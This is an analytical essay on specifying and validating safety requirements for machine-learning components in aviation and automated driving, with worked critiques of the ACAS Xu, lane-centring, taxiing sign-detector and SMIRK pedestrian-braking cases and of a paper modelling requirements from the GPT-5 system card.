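Engineers can make the first claim almost entirely true. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid controller that uses a stored table entry when one covers the input and runs the network otherwise. If the stored entries include every one that the network gets wrong, the hybrid agrees with the table everywhere, including where the table is mistaken.

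Checking the second claim is now a standard exercise. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten properties, as 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas some of the original checks took days or never finished. Faster solvers make it practical to check more properties, but someone still has to decide which properties to check.

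The third claim is closest to what people want from the system, and whether it holds depends heavily on the assumed speeds. Bak and Tran proved that no collision occurs if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, provided that the rounding becomes part of the system. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 mph, faster than an airliner cruises. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original networks.

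An earlier proof had a similar limitation. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) developed a method that can allow for sensor error and pilot delay. According to Bak and Tran, the method proved a simpler relative of ACAS Xu safe, but only with the two speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe at those speeds. An operational design domain that narrow is of little use to an aircraft that may meet intruders at any speed. Verifying a network together with the aircraft's motion remains harder than verifying the network alone, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) treats combining the two in one scalable method as a research question.

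Even a proof for all speeds would be a proof about a model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the step from the model to the real system as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Ĝ is the guarantee proved for a model m and its data x. G is the corresponding guarantee for the real system w in its environment e. A is the set of assumptions that connect the two guarantees, and u is the combination of w, e, m and x. If A is false, the proof is still valid, but G may be false.

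Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems that combine software with physical processes, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common type of guarantee. Of the labels they gave to assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. They conclude that researchers often leave assumptions about perception implicit, even where safety depends on them. The percentages alone are weak evidence for this because they do not show how many guarantees depended on perception.

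Bak and Tran state that they assume perfect sensors. This makes the collisions they found more convincing, since the networks failed even under ideal conditions, but it weakens a proof of safety. If a drone used an ML component to estimate ρ, θ and ψ from camera images, property 3 could hold for the estimates while the real intruder was somewhere else. That component would need a different kind of requirement, such as a perception contract.

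## Lane centring: deriving a network's requirements from a vehicle-level safety target

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which were trained to copy a table, a network that finds lane markings in camera images has no such reference. Engineers can instead start with the harm the vehicle must avoid and work down, step by step, to the performance the network needs. If every step is valid, a network that meets its requirements keeps the vehicle within its safety target.

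According to *The Missing Link* (2022), safety cases for automated driving set safety requirements for the whole vehicle, newer proposals covered perception components on their own, and no argument connected the two. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025) tried to connect them for automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Requirements are traceable if a reviewer can follow each one up to the requirement it serves and down to the requirements that implement it. The researchers call their study the first detailed one of this kind for an ML component, although Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) had already tried to trace ML requirements to system safety in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*.

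The imagined car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 metres per second (about 69 mph), without overtaking, on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. An ML component detects the lane markings in each camera frame, a lane tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The paper reports no test results for an actual network, so readers have to judge the case study on its reasoning.

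### From the vehicle to the detector

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Any error above 0.66 m in the car's estimated lateral position ends within 143 frames; the permitted failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
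| ML component | Limits on position error, false detections, missed markings and long runs without a detection |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 and a mean squared error below 0.66 m |

Shahbeigi and colleagues divided the vehicle's failure budget using published failure rates for autonomous-vehicle components, and allocated just under half of it to the perception function. These rates are a reasonable starting point, but they do not show how often a particular network will misread a road.

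The limit of 0.66 metres comes from a calculation of the safe drivable area, but the paper does not show this calculation. The widths of the car and the lane allow a partial check. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.7-metre lane has (3.7 − 1.8) ÷ 2 = 0.95 metres between its side and the edge of the lane, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres to spare.

The time limit is harder to assess. A later requirement allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which matches the 0.94 seconds of extrapolation if the camera records 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. The time limit restricts how long a large error may last but not its size. If a wrong estimate turned the car about 1.2 degrees off course, it would drift sideways at two-thirds of a metre per second and reach the edge of its lane within the permitted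 time. Whether it could drift that fast depends on the controller, so a reviewer would need the missing derivation to tell whether 143 frames is safe.

### A template for requirements on learned components

Engineers often write requirements in a fixed sentence pattern to avoid ambiguity. One such pattern, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), would produce a requirement that the detector output lane positions whenever markings are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues object that this requirement leaves out how accurate the positions must be, how often the detector may be wrong and under what conditions. An earlier survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins similarly warned that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit components that learn from data.

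Their own template has eight slots. The example in the right-hand column is invented, but its numbers come from the case study:

| Slot | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Part of the operational design domain where the requirement applies | On a dry highway in daylight, |
| Condition | Circumstance that activates the requirement | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | Measurable quantity linked to the output | the lateral position error |
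| Relation | Comparison, after the word SHALL | SHALL not exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | Threshold for the metric | 0.66 m |
| Input number | Number of inputs over which engineers evaluate the metric | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
| Probability of failure | Tolerable chance of violating the requirement | with a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, |
| Confidence | How reliably the statement must hold | always |

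The context and condition are the safety contract's assumptions, and the rest is its guarantee. The slot for the number of inputs is the most useful addition because it distinguishes scattered misses from consecutive ones, which a miss rate alone cannot do. The confidence slot is less settled, because Shahbeigi and colleagues define it partly as how often the condition must hold and partly as uncertainty about the requirement itself, and leave the details to later work.

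The researchers use the template to write four requirements for the lane detector. The first limits the position error. The second concerns false detections and has the detector ignore anything shorter than 30 centimetres, so that it doesn't report debris or flakes of old paint as a lane. The third requires the detector to find safety-critical markings reliably, and the fourth limits long runs of frames without a detection. Even a sensible detail like the 30-centimetre threshold can easily open a gap. On a badly worn road, every remaining piece of a line could be shorter than that, and a detector that ignored all of them would still meet the second requirement. The researchers say they expect to refine the threshold after testing.

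### From 143 frames to an accuracy of 0.889

An ML developer cannot train a network directly on "no more than 143 bad frames in a row", so Shahbeigi and colleagues convert the limit into an accuracy for single frames. They assume the first frame fails with probability p and that this probability grows by 5% with each further frame. The probability that all 143 frames fail must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that p must be below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973.

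They do not print the formula. The reconstruction below recovers their result, but the formula and the checks that follow are not in their paper. If frame i fails with probability p · 1.05ⁱ, for i from 0 to 142, the product of all 143 probabilities must satisfy

p¹⁴³ · 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The exponents of 1.05 add up to 10,153, or 143 × 71. Taking the 143rd root of both sides gives

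p · 1.05⁷¹ ≤ 0.862

Since 1.05⁷¹ is about 31.9, p can be at most 0.027.

The arithmetic is right, but some of the terms it treats as probabilities exceed 1. With p = 0.027, the term p · 1.05ⁱ passes 1 after 75 frames and reaches about 27 by the last frame. These terms enlarge the product and make the limit on p far stricter than the assumptions justify. Capping every term at 1 raises the limit to 0.24.

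The answer depends mostly on how failures in neighbouring frames are related:

| Assumption about the 143 frames | Largest permitted p | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability grows by 5% per frame, without a cap | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| Probability grows by 5% per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Frames fail independently with the same probability | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| All frames fail together or not at all | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

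A detector's failures on successive frames are not independent. At 100 frames per second, the car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so a network that misses a faded line in one image will probably miss it in the next, which looks almost the same. If failures were independent, even a detector that is wrong six times out of seven would be acceptable, because it would almost never fail 143 times in a row.

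Shahbeigi and colleagues describe their growth model as conservative. It is stricter than assuming independence, but still very optimistic for consecutive frames, which are nearly identical images. The expression p · 1.05ⁱ is best read as the chance that a frame fails when all the earlier frames in the run have failed. With p = 0.027, a failure in the first frame would then raise the chance of failure in the second only to about 0.028.

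The assumed growth rate also affects the accuracy requirement much more than the safety target of 10⁻⁸ per hour does, even though the requirement can be traced to that target. Making the target a thousand times stricter lowers the permitted p by only about 5%, because the calculation takes the 143rd root of the target. Lowering the growth rate from 5% to 4% doubles the permitted p, and raising it to 6% halves it. The paper gives no evidence for the 5% rate.

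The last step is the least clear. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.973 but choose 0.889, saying that they balanced the calculation against architectural mitigations and offline validation results. They do not identify the mitigations or report the results. The change permits errors in 11.1% of frames instead of 2.7%, about four times as many. The lower threshold might be justified, for instance if the lane tracker rejects most wrong detections, but a reader cannot check this. For this threshold, the traceability table refers to a justification mark that does not appear in the section it names.

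Shahbeigi and colleagues treat systematic failures separately. If some feature of the road always confuses the network, the failure lasts as long as the feature is in view, however accurate the network is overall. They conclude that developers must eliminate such failures, and that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, so the safety process must start again. But a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so almost any error in a recorded test set can be reproduced. Without a way to decide which errors count, engineers would keep restarting the process and never finish.

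### Recall, precision and position

Accuracy can look good when one type of frame dominates the test data, so Shahbeigi and colleagues add recall and precision. Recall is the share of real markings that the network detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The thresholds follow from two limits. False and missed detections together may affect at most 2.7% of frames, and frames without a detection, whether or not a marking was there, may make up at most 79.8%. The researchers explore the combinations that satisfy both limits and arrive at a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

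The limit of 2.7% contradicts the relaxed accuracy requirement. The paper defines accuracy as 1 minus the share of wrong frames, so the limit implies an accuracy of at least 0.973. A network with an accuracy of 0.889 would meet the relaxed requirement but violate the assumption behind the other two requirements.

The 79.8% figure rests on another inconsistency. It is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which assumes that frames fail independently, whereas the other limit uses 5% growth. With that growth, the figure would have been about 8%. This limit also covers frames in which the network correctly reports that there is no marking, and the network cannot control how often that happens. A perfect detector would exceed the 94-frame limit on any unmarked stretch longer than about 29 metres. That part of the requirement is an assumption about the road and belongs in the operational design domain.

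Meeting the thresholds also does not guarantee meeting the limits used to derive them. On a road where every frame contains a marking, a network with a recall of 0.91 misses the marking in 9% of frames, more than three times the permitted 2.7%. Meeting the thresholds is not necessary either, since some combinations satisfy both limits with a recall of only 0.88 or a precision of only 0.87. The published thresholds may reflect further constraints, but the paper does not list any.

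The requirement on position is a mean squared error below 0.66 metres, but a mean squared error in position should be in square metres. If the researchers meant 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be as large as its square root, 0.81 metres, which the perception requirement does not permit for longer than 143 frames. If they meant that the root of the mean squared error must stay below 0.66 metres, the units are right, but a network could still meet the requirement despite a long run of large errors.

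The same problem affects accuracy and recall. Suppose that a network processes 10,000 frames of a marked road and misses the markings in 200 consecutive frames. Its accuracy and recall are both 0.98, and its precision is 1. If its position error in the remaining frames is small, it meets all four network requirements. But the car has travelled for two seconds, or 62 metres, without detecting its lane, more than twice the 0.94 seconds for which the tracker may extrapolate. By the test from the first section, the network requirements alone have a specification insufficiency. Engineers can close this gap by keeping the limit on consecutive missed frames as a separate requirement and testing the network on continuous video.

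Some of these problems may come from a lack of space. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they left out the full derivations for this reason and promise them in follow-up work, which does not appear to have been published by November 2026. The closest later publication is *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026), which proposes a general way to model the conditions in which a system can operate safely and to derive requirements from them, with examples from automated driving.

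### Covering the operational design domain piece by piece

All these thresholds apply to a single set of conditions. To extend them to the whole operational design domain, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide it into partial operational domains, such as a highway in sunshine and the same highway in rain. They start with one partial domain and vary the attributes that affect the network, such as weather or road surface quality. They link each partial domain to a set of performance requirements. The requirements cover the full domain when the partial domains together contain every relevant condition in it.

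This is an argument for relative completeness, with the description of the operational design domain as the reference. As with separate requirements for subgroups of patients, good results in sunshine cannot compensate for bad results in rain. The researchers also ask engineers to record the attributes they exclude as irrelevant, so that a reviewer can challenge the exclusions. In their own example, the researchers suggest that air temperature may not need to be included, but a related paper with several of the same authors lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a camera's images.

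That paper, by Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, works the method out for camera degradation. It starts from an existing list of thirty factors and keeps 22, sorted into five types. Each factor has two or three states, such as no, light or heavy scratches on the lens. The researchers list the combinations of states within each type and remove those they consider impossible:

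| Type of factor | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

This gives a manageable 252 situations, but it omits combinations of conditions from different grids, such as a scratched lens and a low sun, which together could blind a camera that works with either one alone. Including every combination across the five types would produce about 80.6 million situations. The researchers acknowledge that scale is a problem and propose looking for ways to select the most critical situations.

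The case study's method of merging partial domains creates a similar difficulty. Each domain is drawn as a tree of attributes, and merging a sunny domain with a rainy one produces a tree containing both kinds of weather. Suppose engineers write requirements for a straight road in sunshine, a straight road in rain and a curved road in sunshine. The merged tree then contains sun, rain, straight roads and curved roads, so comparing it with the full domain reveals no gap, even though nobody has considered a curved road in rain. To avoid this, engineers would have to compare combinations of attributes, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

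The researchers state that the factor list also omits rare effects such as reflections that make an object appear twice. They exclude factors that only slow the camera or make it drop frames, because these do not change the content of an image. That exclusion could be dangerous for lane centring. If the camera slowed from 100 to 50 frames per second, the permitted 143 frames would last 2.86 seconds instead of 1.43, and the requirement would still be satisfied.

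Finally, the expert judgements in the camera paper are illustrative. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues assume that sensor engineers and safety assessors would confirm which factors matter, but they did not consult any. The paper shows how to organise a list of conditions but does not test whether experts would produce a good one.

### The same method in an aircraft

A derivation for an aircraft warning system is a useful comparison because its formula and inputs are public. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, examines a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. An earlier safety assessment had allowed the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Pai assumes two signs per flight and so uses half that figure, 2 ×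 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If m is the probability of missing the sign in one image and the images are independent, the requirement is

sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴

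C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The largest m that satisfies this is about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and requires a recall of at least 0.9. These figures are correct.

The independence assumption is again the weak point, as Pai acknowledges, because the images come from one continuous video and are therefore correlated. He argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements, provided engineers do not rely on it when they verify the finished system. He also argues that the requirements are the minimum needed, because random failures lie between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong.

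The second argument does not support the figure for single images. Suppose one sign in ten is faded, and a detector misses the faded signs in every image but always recognises the others. Its recall is 0.9, as required, but it fails to warn the pilots at one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. If all 12 images succeed or fail together, m has to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ rather than 0.124.

The first argument is better, because Pai keeps the limit on missed signs per taxi operation as a separate requirement, which a detector that always missed the faded sign would fail. Engineers can also test that requirement directly, since about 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign would support a rate below his target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. For the lane-centring target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same confidence would require about 300 million failure-free hours of driving. Engineers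 who cannot test the top-level target directly have to rely much more on the derivation, so mistaken assumptions in it matter more.

Pai's requirements also cover only part of the problem, because he assumes that nothing nearby resembles a No Entry sign and leaves false alarms to future work. He notes that this makes the current requirements too optimistic. The permitted miss rate also depends on the choice of model. The earlier assessment used a Poisson distribution and confirmed a sign after five detections, and it permitted a miss rate of 0.19 per image, almost twice Pai's figure.

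### What traceability can establish

Traceability is most useful when something changes or when a reviewer disagrees. If the car's camera records fewer frames per second, the links show that the limits of 94 and 143 frames need to be recalculated, along with the thresholds below them. Reviewers can see the conflict between 0.889 and 0.973 only because Shahbeigi and colleagues recorded where both figures came from. If a developer had required an accuracy of 0.889 without explanation, reviewers would have had no derivation to check. AMLAS, the York guidance on safety cases for ML components, calls for safety requirements at this level but does not prescribe how to specify them, so even a flawed worked example is useful. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (August 2026) noted that the field still needs a systematic process for reasoning about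 such requirements.

To show that a lower requirement is sufficient for an upper one, engineers need a proof of Zave and Jackson's K, S ⊢ R (knowledge of the world K and specification S together entail requirement R), not just a link between the two. In the lane-centring case, the 5% growth rate is part of K. It is a claim about how failures follow one another in real video, and engineers could measure it by recording how often a missed marking in one frame is followed by another miss in the next. Until they do, the accuracy threshold depends on a guess, even if every requirement is linked to the one above it.

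Traceability also starts from requirements that somebody has already written. The lane detector's requirements concern finding the markings that exist, but on a highway under repair the old lines may still be visible next to the temporary ones. A detector could report the old lines correctly, meet every network requirement and still lead the car out of its proper lane, violating the vehicle-level requirement to stay within the safe drivable area. Unless the operational design domain excludes roadworks, this is a specification insufficiency, because no requirement on the detector distinguishes current markings from outdated ones. A missing requirement has no links, so following the existing links would not reveal the omission. Someone would have to notice it by comparing the requirements with what happens on real highways.

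## A pedestrian braking system with a public safety case: checking requirements by review

Engineers often rely on review to find missing requirements. People who know the vehicle, the road and the technology read the requirements and object to whatever seems wrong or missing. A Swedish research project used this kind of review for SMIRK, a system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK's requirements, test results and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software and data, so outsiders can check what the reviewers found and what they missed.

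### Two claims that AMLAS keeps apart

The project followed AMLAS, the York guidance on safety cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, the first two of which concern requirements. Engineers begin with the safety requirements for the whole system and allocate some of them to the ML component. At this point, the requirements could apply equally to ordinary software.

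In the second stage, engineers translate the allocated requirements into ones they can measure on a model. These always include performance, such as how accurately the model locates a person, and robustness, or how well it handles inputs that differ from its training data. The measures have to reflect how dangerous each error is. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more hazardous than misreading it as 30 mph, but both count as one error in an accuracy score.

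Someone then has to validate the translated requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues mention two common methods. Domain experts can review the documents, or engineers can build a system that meets the requirements and observe it in a simulator. The simulation applies the test from the first section by showing whether a system that meets its requirements can still cause harm.

The argument pattern for this stage has one top claim, that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. Two separate claims support it:

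- The ML requirements are a valid development of the allocated requirements.
- The model satisfies the ML requirements.

Validation results support the first claim, and test results support the second. Neither claim covers the allocated requirements. The argument pattern for the first stage includes an explicit assumption that these requirements are correct, and engineers must justify that assumption in the safety case for the whole system. If the vehicle's requirements omit a hazard, every claim about the ML component can be true while the hazard remains.

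AMLAS is meant to be iterative. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain that when tests reveal conditions in which a model fails, engineers may have to change the robustness requirements and collect more data.

### From "shall stop" to 50 metres

SMIRK's developers adapted most of their requirements from an earlier example by Gauerhof and colleagues, researchers at York and the car supplier Bosch. In that example, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing in a British town. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone, so the vehicle-level requirement is that it "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing".

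The researchers then asked what the object detector has to do for the car to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. They decided that it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. It must also locate each person to within 50 centimetres, which the researchers judged sufficient.

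Because the researchers published their reasoning, a reader can check it. They assume that comfortable braking reduces the speed by about 20 km/h every second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, which gives a stopping distance of 25 metres, not the 50 metres they give. Braking half as hard would take 50 metres. The discrepancy here is on the safe side, and the extra distance may allow for processing time, although the researchers do not say so.

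More dangerously, the researchers assume that anyone more than one metre from the crossing will not cross before the car arrives. At 60 km/h, the car covers 50 metres in three seconds, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in that time. Someone three metres from the crossing when the car has to decide whether to brake could be on it when the car gets there. The researchers also assume that nobody crosses anywhere else, which they present as a simplification. Uber's software in Tempe failed to allow for someone crossing elsewhere. Because the researchers put the assumption in writing, a reviewer can object to it.

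Gauerhof and colleagues also used the requirements to assess JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. The videos showed no British "pelican" crossings and nobody with an umbrella, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on JAAD had a miss rate of 29%, averaged over several false-alarm levels, and 47% for people who appeared only 50 to 75 pixels tall. If the requirements hadn't been written down, the researchers could have reported the 29% without noticing that the data were unsuitable for the task.

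### SMIRK's requirements

SMIRK's vehicle-level requirement is to start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a workshop, representatives of all the project's partner organisations identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated ghost braking as harder for a driver to control, since a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot counteract sudden braking.

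The developers kept the operational design domain small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings, during the day, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in the main requirements:

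| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% for pedestrians within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | No more than 7% within 50 m |
| False positives | No more than 0.1% per image within 80 m |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 m is missed more than once |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second |

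The robustness requirements also require the component to work in every situation in the domain and for pedestrians of any upright pose, size and appearance. All these requirements apply only once the radar has detected something, so they do not cover a pedestrian whom the radar misses.

Some of the thresholds have a weak basis. The 93% comes from an illustrative performance requirement in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility study and in system tests, but they do not derive it from a tolerable collision rate, the approach Shahbeigi and colleagues tried for lane centring. The limit of one miss in five frames covers a longer period in SMIRK than in the York and Bosch example they adopted it from. Five frames last half a second at SMIRK's 10 images per second, but a sixth of a second at the example's 30.

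### What the reviewers did

The project used Fagan inspections, a formal review method from the 1970s, to check the system requirements and the specification of the training and test data. The reviewers came from the partner organisations and all worked in automotive research and development. The lead authors gave them a checklist and asked each to read from a perspective that suited their expertise. The reviewers read each document alone and noted problems, then went through the whole text together two weeks later. The authors then revised it, and whoever had raised an issue checked the correction.

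Reviewers inspected the requirements and noticed omissions, which led to two additions requiring robustness to differences in pedestrians' size and appearance. Both are sensible, because a child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance and a detector can easily learn to rely on clothing. But neither addition had a threshold, so the testers could overlook a problem with appearance.

### What the tests showed

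Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images kept out of training. They tested the pedestrian detector alone and then with a "safety cage", which rejects objects that do not resemble the training data. The cage contains a second network that compresses the image of each detected object and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unfamiliar, so the car does not brake for it.

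| Measure | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The cage corrected this by rejecting all the cubes and pyramids that stood in for other objects, but it also rejected real pedestrians. The last row contradicts Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the complete component met every requirement, because the written requirement permits two or more misses in only 1% of sequences. The preprint's results table uses a limit of 3% without explaining the change.

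The average also hides a difference between pedestrians. The three figures in the test images were a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. With the cage switched on, the number of images in which the component missed the woman rose from 74 to 87, while the number in which it missed the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600. Each figure appears within 50 metres in about 29,000 images, and the published counts imply that nearly all the misses of the road worker were in that range. The component therefore missed him in about 9% of those images, more than the 7% allowed overall.

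A likely reason is that the three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage treated a man in work clothes as unfamiliar. SMIRK must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios and also reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. These requirements conflict when a pedestrian looks unlike those in the training data. If the 7% limit applies only to the average, the component can meet it and still miss road workers, which is a specification insufficiency. If the limit applies to every appearance, missing them is a performance insufficiency. The reviewers' requirement on appearance contains no number, so it does not settle which reading applies. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most difficult group, but not the road worker.

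A rejection also matters more than an ordinary miss. If the detector misses someone in one frame, it can find them a tenth of a second later, but once the cage rejects an object, the object stays rejected in all later frames. The developers chose this rule because each scenario contains only one object. A limit on the share of missed images does not distinguish between the two errors.

The system tests were more reassuring about road workers. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. Four involved the road worker, and SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25. It also never braked for any of the geometric shapes. But it hit the pedestrian in two scenarios:

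- In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second before impact.
- In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at 15.99 metres per second, having started at 16.

The short distance alone does not easily explain the second result. If the car had braked as hard as in the first collision, it would have hit the pedestrian at less than 12 metres per second. Yet the scenario counts as a success under the test plan, which requires only that SMIRK start braking. The vehicle-level requirement has the same wording. The developers intended the braking to avoid the collision or at least soften it, but they wrote this only in the explanation beneath the requirement.

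These simulations also do little to validate the thresholds. The detector in the simulated car missed fewer pedestrians than its requirements allow, so the results do not show what would happen with one that only just met them. The simulator contains each pedestrian's true position, so engineers could replace the detector with an artificial one set to miss the pedestrian in 7% of images, either scattered or in long runs. If the car then hit people it could have avoided, the requirement would be too weak.

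### What the simulation leaves out

Borg and colleagues generated all the images in a commercial simulator. Every child in its catalogue is a boy and every road worker is a man. The scenery hardly varies except for moving clouds, and only scripted objects appear. Apart from empty scenes, the only non-pedestrian examples are five geometric shapes. The developers acknowledge that this especially limits the evidence about false alarms. A real rural road has deer, signposts and bushes, and rejecting a pyramid is little evidence that the system would reject any of them. All the pedestrians also share one radar signature, and all the shapes share another.

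The cage works only for objects at least 10 metres away, because it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person at close range. The developers also tried it on whole images to detect nightfall or heavy fog. The results were promising, but in that form it could not pick out the shapes. The final version examines only the area around a detected object, so it is not a general check that the car is still within its operational design domain.

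The requirements exclude people sitting or lying on the road. In the Cruise crash, the taxi hit the woman while she was lying in its lane. The exclusion is legitimate for a demonstrator, and RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, which hosts the software, warns against using it in a real vehicle. For a product, the developers would have to explain how the car avoids meeting anyone who has fallen.

### More than one list

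SMIRK's developers based their requirements on a hazard workshop and an earlier example. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, proposed a broader basis in its 2021 template for safety cases for autonomous systems. The template bases the argument that the requirements are complete on hazard analysis, legal constraints and checklists that experts have reviewed.

These sources can cover each other's omissions. Traffic law includes the duty to stop for a school bus even if nobody mentions it at a hazard workshop, and a workshop may identify the danger of moving a car with someone underneath it even if no law does. Checking the requirements against each source therefore gives a stronger form of relative completeness than checking them against a single list. But the sources have to be independent, because experts who both run the hazard workshop and approve the checklist may leave the same thing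 out of both.

### Reconstructing requirements from a system card

A reviewer can also work backwards from a product's published safety claims to its requirements. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, a paper by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues at a 2026 workshop on model-driven requirements engineering, does this for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. In that 60-page document from August 2025, OpenAI makes many claims about the safety of its language model but seldom states the requirements behind them.

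Two annotators, one specialising in AI safety practice and the other in machine learning, collected the claims. An expert in requirements and safety-critical systems joined them for about 10 hours of meetings to resolve disagreements. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements from them. The researchers then drew diagrams that connect a requirement to the strategies and evidence meant to support it.

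The amount of evidence varied widely between requirements. Twenty-nine claims supported the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. Only one, a benchmark result, supported "GPT-5 shall be fair", and OpenAI had not defined fairness. On emotional dependency, the researchers found no measurable behaviour, only an intention to do more research. Their diagram of the weapons requirement showed that the safety case for chemical risks had less support than the one for biological risks and depended more on safeguards around the model. OpenAI discusses both risks in one chapter, which makes this difference easy to miss.

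Khuu and colleagues made unstated requirements explicit and showed where the support for them was weak. However, they derived all 22 requirements from OpenAI's claims, so their method cannot reveal a requirement that the document neither states nor implies. They acknowledge that they would need to interview the people who wrote the document to find out whether OpenAI agrees with the list.

The researchers' list requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a potentially dangerous capability, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the requirement was probably meant to limit it. Three people with different specialisms had agreed on the wording, which suggests that review might not catch such errors.

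### Blind spots that reviewers share

Review works best on problems that are visible in the text. A reader can notice that a figure is 1% on one page and 3% on another, or that a requirement has no threshold. It is harder to notice that a hazard has been left out entirely, because nothing in the text points to it. Reviewers with the same training and experience as the writers are likely to overlook the same hazards.

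Borg and colleagues used a statistical method called capture-recapture to estimate how much work remained after the inspections. In its simplest form, if one reviewer finds n₁ problems, another finds n₂, and m problems are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

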